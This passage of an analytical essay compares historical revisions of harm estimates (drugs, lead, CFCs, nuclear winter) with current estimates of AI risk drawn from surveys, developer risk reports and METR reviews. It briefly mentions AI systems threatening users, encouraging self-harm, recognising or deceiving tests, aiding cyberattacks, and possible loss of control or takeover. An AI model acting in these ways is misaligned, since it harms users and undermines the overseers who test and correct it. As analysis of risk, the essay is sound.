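The share of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined. Under the strict definition, 5% of the 88 cases were false alarms. Including all the unregulated alarms raises the share to 17%, and including the unresolved cases as well raises it to 53%. The highest figure is certainly too high, because it counts the alarm about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, as false. But some unresolved cases now look more like false alarms. For example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization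 concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer.

These percentages don't measure how often warnings turn out to be false. The 88 cases came largely from a few authors who wanted to show that regulators overreact, and the review is good evidence that those authors were often wrong. Calculating a false alarm rate would require a list of all warnings, including those forgotten within a year. Hansen and Tickner write that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings, but they are comparing two collections that different people assembled under different rules. They also point out that regulators are slow and reluctant to act on weak evidence. Such regulators would rarely restrict something harmless, even if many warnings were false.

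A warning can also be false and still worth acting on. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all the damage of a similar pandemic, the programme would have paid for itself if the chance of one was at least 2–4%. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of the roughly 40 million people who had it, or about 200–400 people. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

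### Direction, size and speed

Upward revisions of harm on the labels of new medicines clearly outnumber downward ones, partly because of what regulators record. Roughly a third of new drugs get a notable safety action within about ten years, and in most counts 1–4% are withdrawn for safety reasons. Either figure is defensible as a base rate for serious surprises, and so is one in between, such as the 10–20% of drugs that eventually gain a boxed warning or are withdrawn.

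None of these counts shows by what factor estimates of harm typically change. A tenfold rise in estimated total harm must be rarer than a new warning, but nobody has measured how much rarer. The rate could be higher for other technologies than for drugs, because few of them go through trials before they go on sale. It could also be lower, because people take drugs in doses strong enough to change how the body works, and many other products don't have that effect.

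The first action usually comes two to four years after approval, far sooner than for asbestos or lead. Doctors know which patients take a drug, and they have a system for reporting injuries. A harm that takes decades to appear would still be missing from most of these studies, including Downing's.

For some technologies, whether estimates of harm have gone up or down depends on when someone checks. Forecasts of ozone loss from CFCs fell for five years before the ozone hole appeared, and estimates of nuclear winter became milder in the "nuclear autumn" debate before they rose again. The European Environment Agency's first collection includes BSE, or mad cow disease, as a neglected warning, because officials were slow to recognise that it could kill people. The Scientific Alliance accepts that those deaths were avoidable in hindsight, but points out that credible later projections greatly overestimated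 the human toll.

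## Present estimates of AI risk and how they have moved

People may use "AI risk" to mean harm that has already happened, accidents and attacks that they expect within a few years, or the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Different groups estimate each of these with different methods, and one estimate can rise while another stays the same.

### Harm already seen

Nobody keeps a full count of injuries or losses from AI. The best figures are for fraud. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 total, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). But this figure covers all online crime, and criminals would probably have cheated many of the same victims without AI.

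Counts of AI incidents come mostly from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from 2024 in a public database, 56% more than in 2023. Such counts rise when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, even if AI is no more dangerous. Security incidents often become public only because a company discloses them. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

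Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

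Proving every case the states cite wouldn't show how common such injuries are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and talking to one may have helped some of these users. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, which is as hard as it was for social media.

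### Harm expected soon

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, had a 50% chance of coming by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by then (0.62 × 0.5). They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Forecasters have no comparable past events to check these figures against, and they may disagree about how much of an attack AI has to carry out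 before it counts as the cause.

Developers publish estimates too, usually in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a chain of claims to reach an overall risk rating such as "low". On misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its makers did not intend, the report argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably stop most harmful behaviour. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken much of the evidence. Because these ratings are not numbers, a revision factor cannot be calculated from them.

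Anthropic's ratings of the risks from its AI have moved up a little. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by its models very low but not negligible, according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also rated one kind of chemical and biological risk as worse than it had thought, because it had missed a gap in its screening software for 11 months.

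Outside reviewers have criticized the arguments more than the ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported that rating. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of its core threats (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

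Reviewers often depend on what an AI company lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own text. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it removed nothing.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads and more than 30 countries back, reviews evidence and gives no probability of catastrophe, but successive editions have reported growing concern about biological weapons. The interim edition of May 2024 found no strong evidence that current systems raised this risk. The January 2025 edition noted that OpenAI had raised its own rating of the danger from low to medium. By February 2026, several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. This upward revision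 concerns what models might make possible and is not based on recorded harm.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

The most cited estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). For this survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The wording of the questions varied between respondents.

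| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI that beats people at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% | 9.0% |

The answers in the third row are higher than those in the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. For the last row, people had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have lowered the high answers.

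The means are well above the medians because some people gave very high answers. For the first question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, so the result would be too high if they were also more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

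### Experts against skilled forecasters

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters debated each other's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The AI Impacts questions included futures in which billions of people survive but are completely disempowered, but the tournament's extinction estimates exclude them because it defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

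Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and the two groups again converged very little. They were much closer on the chance of a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so much of the dispute was about how soon and how severe the harm would be.

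In 2026, superforecasters rated the 50-death event as more likely than the experts did, so they do not dismiss all AI risks. The two groups disagree about outcomes with no precedent, where a good record on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of accuracy.

### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys cover a wider range than the old ones, mostly because they questioned different people.

| Who answered | Date | Outcome | Median |
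|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
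| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports that the 25% comes from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of working on it, and one critic complained that the organisers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook. The participants also differed in what they took "disempowerment" to mean. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

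Self-selection can raise the figure further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of 40–60% to nearly the same question that researchers had answered with 5%. The Harvard version added a mention of "unimpeded" AI progress.

When researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI professionals an open-ended question about what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. This doesn't contradict the 5% median, because someone who sees a one-in-20 chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud. Some experts may never have considered the arguments for existential risk. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why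 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources.

The largest effect of wording appeared in a study by the tournament's organisers, where college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed nearly a millionfold depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less with wording, but nobody has tried the same experiment on them.

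Nobody can check how the individuals quoted here arrived at their estimates, which run from effectively zero, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) adds about 50% from the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

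Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the main AI Impacts question to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than researchers' did. The models learned from texts that include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their agreement is not independent support for 10%.

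### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but many forecasts of what AI would be able to do have resolved.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Won in July 2025 |
| AI can solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | Even odds by 2050 | Solved in November 2026 |
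| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by the end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

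The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and the second from Grace and colleagues. The problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Levent Alpoge proved, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a problem of this rank by 2040. The other rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which covers 421 people, most of whom expected fast progress and a high risk of disaster.

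Broad groups of experts underestimated AI progress. The enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey were much better at predicting AI's scores on tests of ability, but they still underestimated how fast the AI business would grow. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear danger to "high" in 2025, which it did. Outside AI, participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on hydrogen and on capturing carbon from the air.

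The more accurate forecasters in the tournament disagree about catastrophe. Accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). After examining the company's private data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up.

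METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models.

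Some of the difference between August and November may be real growth. METR's own tests had also missed the change. In June, METR (2026) gave a new Claude model 38 of its hardest software tasks and saw roughly the progress that the existing trend predicted, but the tasks were too few and too easy to find the model's limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, likewise warn that it is becoming more difficult to measure these abilities.

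Outsiders can't fully check METR's November estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates because of METR's estimate. Its forecasts had moved both ways before:

- In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.
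- In December 2025 a new model pushed its date for automated programming about three years later.
- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%.
- By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)).
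- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. They used several methods, but most of the change came from METR's report, so the two publications are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

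### Predicted harms that did not appear

AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the model for large-scale deception. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected fake AI videos and recordings to mislead voters on a large scale. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of researchers thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger in the survey. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the worst global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

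Little else of that kind followed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In most of the others, people could have cheaply made equally misleading content without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections. Meta was reporting on its own platforms, and fact-checkers miss fakes they don't recognise, but an effect as large as people had feared would have been hard to overlook.

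The forecasters were right that deepfakes would do harm but misjudged who the victims would be. A persuasive fake is more useful to a thief who needs to fool one accountant than to a campaign that needs to change thousands of votes. In early 2024, criminals used a video call with faked colleagues to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

### Faster progress and greater risk

Since 2023, nearly all the clear upward revisions have been to estimates of how fast AI is improving, not of how much harm it will do. The AI Impacts surveys show that the two can move separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

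Faster progress should still raise the estimate for anyone who thinks that it gives people less time to prepare. LEAP's experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and that someone raises their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75%. Their total risk goes from

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

to

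0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%.

Rapid progress has become three times as likely, but the risk has only doubled. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even LEAP's slow scenario describes very capable AI. If so, genuinely slow progress might carry less than a 2% risk. The 10% could also change, for example if researchers became better or worse at controlling advanced models.

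Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI will do all AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people. He thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for AI doing all AI research, but only moderately support a runaway acceleration. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, is more alarmed, and said in November that AI could take over within 6–12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports this along with the views of many sceptics.

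No large survey of catastrophic risk yet reflects these events. LEAP's experts answered in May and June 2026, five months before METR's report. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon" (reply to AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but Kauk was still using the 2023 figures in November 2026. The typical AI researcher's estimate may have risen a lot since 2023, or may still be about 5%.

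## How far the historical record should change an estimate of AI risk

Experts badly underestimated the harm from asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, so it is tempting to infer that present estimates of AI risk are too low as well. That inference needs four premises:

1. Early harm estimates are usually too low.
2. AI resembles the technologies whose estimates rose.
3. People who estimate AI risk have not already allowed for this.
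4. The size of past revisions shows how much to raise the probability of a catastrophe.

### Selected cases on both sides

A handful of cases in which estimates rose cannot support the first premise. Among new medicines, the category with the most complete records, 10–20% eventually gain a boxed warning or leave the market. Serious upward revisions are common enough to plan for, but most estimates never undergo one.

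Histories written for AI policy often leave out false alarms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from the insecure design of the early internet, the tobacco industry's concealment of research, and oil companies' private forecasts of climate change. It adds three examples of regulation that worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts), but none of the six cases is a false alarm. The report states that it is not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies.

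Other cases point the opposite way. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Officials and courts later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

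Hindsight is another problem. The draft of the California report described a "missed opportunity to secure the internet". The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) dates the supposed opportunity to about 1975, six years before engineers defined the Internet Protocol. It argues that nobody can foresee how a transformative technology will affect society, and that governments can usefully plan only three or four years ahead. The point about hindsight is fair, but the time limit is too strict as a general rule, since Rowland and Molina correctly warned in the 1970s that damage from CFCs would last a century or more.

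### Estimates that may already allow for surprises

Whether the third premise holds depends on the type of estimate. Official totals of proven harms tend to rise, but a researcher who gives a 5% chance of human extinction is supposed to have included unknown dangers already, and may have thought about asbestos when choosing the number. If so, raising the 5% because of asbestos would count the same history twice. Nobody has asked the researchers in the big surveys whether they allowed for this history.

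Developers' risk ratings are more exposed, because they rest on explicit arguments that might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Flaws are probably at least that common. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

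The same kind of doubt hardly changes a moderate estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forecaster's reasoning is badly wrong, and that the risk is 10% if it is. These two percentages are invented, but the starting estimates are ones people have given.

| Starting estimate | Calculation | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% | 5.5% |
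| 99% | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10% | 90.1% |

The first estimate rises ninefold, the second barely moves and the third falls. A history of expert error therefore gives people with extreme views, including the most alarmed, a reason to move towards the middle. If the risk were only 1% when the reasoning is wrong, the 5% estimate would fall to 4.6%.

### Why a multiplier does not transfer

The fourth premise is the weakest. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's estimate of yearly deaths from lead was about 6.5 times the older one, but nobody concluded that lead was 6.5 times as likely to cause human extinction. The factor compares two estimates of harm that was already happening. Multiplying a probability by it can also give an impossible result, since 6.5 times a 20% risk is 130%.

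A rising count of small AI harms should raise the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe only if the two are connected. They might be, for example, if the same weak safeguards let through both fraud and attacks on power grids. Establishing that connection would require evidence about AI rather than about earlier technologies.

### Which causes of low estimates apply to AI

The second premise is partly true. Four of the reasons early estimates were too low for other technologies also apply to AI, though not equally to every harm.

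Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group, but the model may still show subtler biases in what it associates with that group. They also cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mainly reflected general ability. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of hiring software, where it is much easier to notice an outright rejection than a slightly lower ranking given to certain applicants for years.

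Exposure to AI is growing, and chatbots already have hundreds of millions of weekly users. Unlike asbestos or CFCs, chatbots also keep changing, so the safety record of an old model is weak evidence about a new one. Casper and his co-authors compare this to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, nine successes would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

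**Data held by developers.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Much of what historians know about asbestos and tobacco companies came out through lawsuits, but it may be harder to get information about AI this way. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims often fail before trial because people need evidence to justify a request for a company's records, and that evidence is in the records.

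Nobody can list in advance the mechanisms of harm that an estimate of AI risk leaves out, but the early internet suggests looking at how systems interact. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it spread to 5–10% of them within a day. Tests of one AI model at a time could likewise miss what happens when many models interact.

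Leaving out a mechanism can also make an estimate too high, as leaving out the oceans did in the first nuclear winter model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan propose one such mechanism for AI. They argue that an organisation will try a system on minor decisions before letting it make important ones, so an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally will fail early. This is a good reply to fears about clumsy systems, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too.

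### How AI differs from the earlier cases

People warned that AI could cause human extinction long before it was in wide use, and their warnings have been prominent. Some of the people building AI agree with them. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly said there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, whereas Thomas Midgley reassured officials about leaded petrol without any experimental data. Catastrophe is therefore a harm that people have already been looking for. However, developers may benefit from making their products sound powerful, and a company that talks openly about extinction may still say little about how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

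Measurement is also faster now. METR took months to detect that Anthropic's research had sped up, while researchers took decades to detect that lead was lowering children's IQ. But METR was measuring what AI can do, and evidence of AI's effects on people arrives more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence about new risks often emerges slowly while the technology changes rapidly. It calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lead to useless or harmful policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected.

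These differences matter most for estimates of catastrophe. Nearly all the factors that led people to underestimate the harms of earlier technologies also apply to AI's everyday harms, so the recorded totals of those harms will probably rise.

### The nearest case for each kind of harm

*AI is (not) the new* (2026) criticises broad comparisons between AI and an earlier technology because they hide which properties the two share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes, for instance, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Comparing one harm at a time makes more sense.

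| Possible AI harm | Nearest case | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots worsening users' mental health | Social media | Unhappy people may use the product more, and companies hold the data | Each user has a different, private conversation |
| Small biases in hiring software | Leaded petrol | A slight effect on many people, who can't tell that they were harmed | Developers can change software quickly, but lead stays in bone |
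| Faulty AI built into other systems | Asbestos | Useful, out of sight and expensive to remove | Owners can repair some systems remotely |
| Misuse of a model that anyone can download | CFCs | Nobody can recall what is already out | Harm requires someone to misuse the model |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Nuclear winter | Nobody can safely observe the event in advance | Scientists understand smoke much better |

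*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as a precedent for the environmental damage from AI's energy use. Both harm people who never bought the product. But scientists already know what carbon dioxide does to the climate, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a surprise like the ozone hole.

The comparison with nuclear winter matters most for estimates of extinction. In both cases, researchers can test single steps, such as how much soot a fire makes or whether a model deceives its testers, but they can't test the whole chain, and the uncertainty about each step compounds. Unlike smoke, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

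Theory can establish that a danger is real and still leave out the worst part of it. The California report argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. That is true of the blast, but for almost 40 years people who reasoned this way overlooked the smoke from the resulting fires, which might kill more people than the blast.

Estimates of nuclear winter have gone both up and down, so they don't show which way estimates of AI risk will move. Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk "speculative" if its true value might be zero and research could show this. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category. Research could also settle whether smoke from burning cities would rise high enough to cool the planet, but it hasn't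 done so in four decades.

### A worked adjustment

A forecaster who wants to allow for error can do so explicitly. Suppose that her best guess for an AI catastrophe is 5%. She gives a 60% weight to that figure being right, 20% to the risk really being 25%, and 20% to its being 1%. Her overall estimate is

0.60 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% + 0.20 × 1% = 3% + 5% + 0.2% = 8.2%.

All of these weights are illustrative. Changing them shows which ones matter.

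| Weight on 1% | Weight on 5% | Weight on the high figure | High figure | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 25% | 6.6% |
| 35% | 60% | 5% | 25% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 13.2% |

The result depends mostly on the high figure and its weight. Replacing the low figure of 1% with zero lowers the result only from 8.2% to 8.0%. Going from 5% to 25% adds 20 points, while going from 5% to 1% removes only four, so the estimate rises unless the low figure is at least five times as likely as the high one. This asymmetry follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the historical record.

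The historical record could help a little with choosing the weights, but with nothing else. Giving a 20% weight to a risk estimate of 25% means accepting a one-in-five chance that the best guess of 5% is too low by a factor of five. No study has measured how often harm estimates rise fivefold, and counts of drug warnings don't provide that frequency. To justify a 20% weight, the forecaster would need reasons specific to AI.

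The adjustment is also wrong if her 5% was already an average over everything she thought possible. A 20% chance of a 25% risk would then account for the whole 5%, so the risk would have to be zero in every other case. She should therefore first check whether 5% was her most likely value or her average.

### Raising the estimate or widening the range

The historical record supports being less certain about AI risk more strongly than it supports raising the estimate. The two are easy to confuse because widening the range of possible values sometimes raises the average, though it doesn't have to. If a forecaster who had put the risk at 5% now assigns a 60% probability to a risk of 5%, 20% to a risk of 9% and 20% to a risk of 1%, her range is wider but her overall estimate is still 5%.

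A policymaker who must decide today and can't revisit the decision needs only her overall estimate of the risk. If she could learn more before deciding, the range around that estimate matters too. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would prevent a $100 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk of disaster is above 10%. At 8.2%, she doesn't buy it, and her expected loss is $8.2 billion.

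Now suppose that research could reveal whether the true risk is 1%, 5% or 25%. She would buy the safeguard only in the last case, and her expected cost would be

0.20 × $10 billion + 0.60 × $5 billion + 0.20 × $1 billion = $5.2 billion.

The research is worth $3 billion to her. It would be worth nothing to someone who had the same estimate of 8.2% but was sure of it. So a person who takes the history seriously, and can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, should pay more for evidence.

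### How much proof a rule should need

Almost everyone in the policy dispute wants better evidence about AI. They disagree about what governments should do before they have it.

Casper and his co-authors think that high standards of proof have often delayed regulation. They print three unlabelled passages, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress opposing an AI bill in 2024, and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but people who opposed the warning labels on saccharin could have written the same words and been right.

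In their better argument, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as releasing a certain model. Process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report accidents. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing knowledge and usually costs little. Without such a rule, some evidence may never exist, since lawyers warn companies that written records of a danger can be used against them in court.

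Rishi Bommasani and 19 other scholars took a similar position in Science in July 2025. Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that they want governments to speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't stop them from acting. He agrees that people have used calls for evidence to block regulation. In an earlier article that Casper's group criticised, he and others had argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The two groups therefore largely agree on reporting rules but differ more on how long governments should wait before imposing strict limits.

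Kapoor and Narayanan object to basing policy on probabilities of catastrophe at all. They argue that these probabilities are unfounded because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

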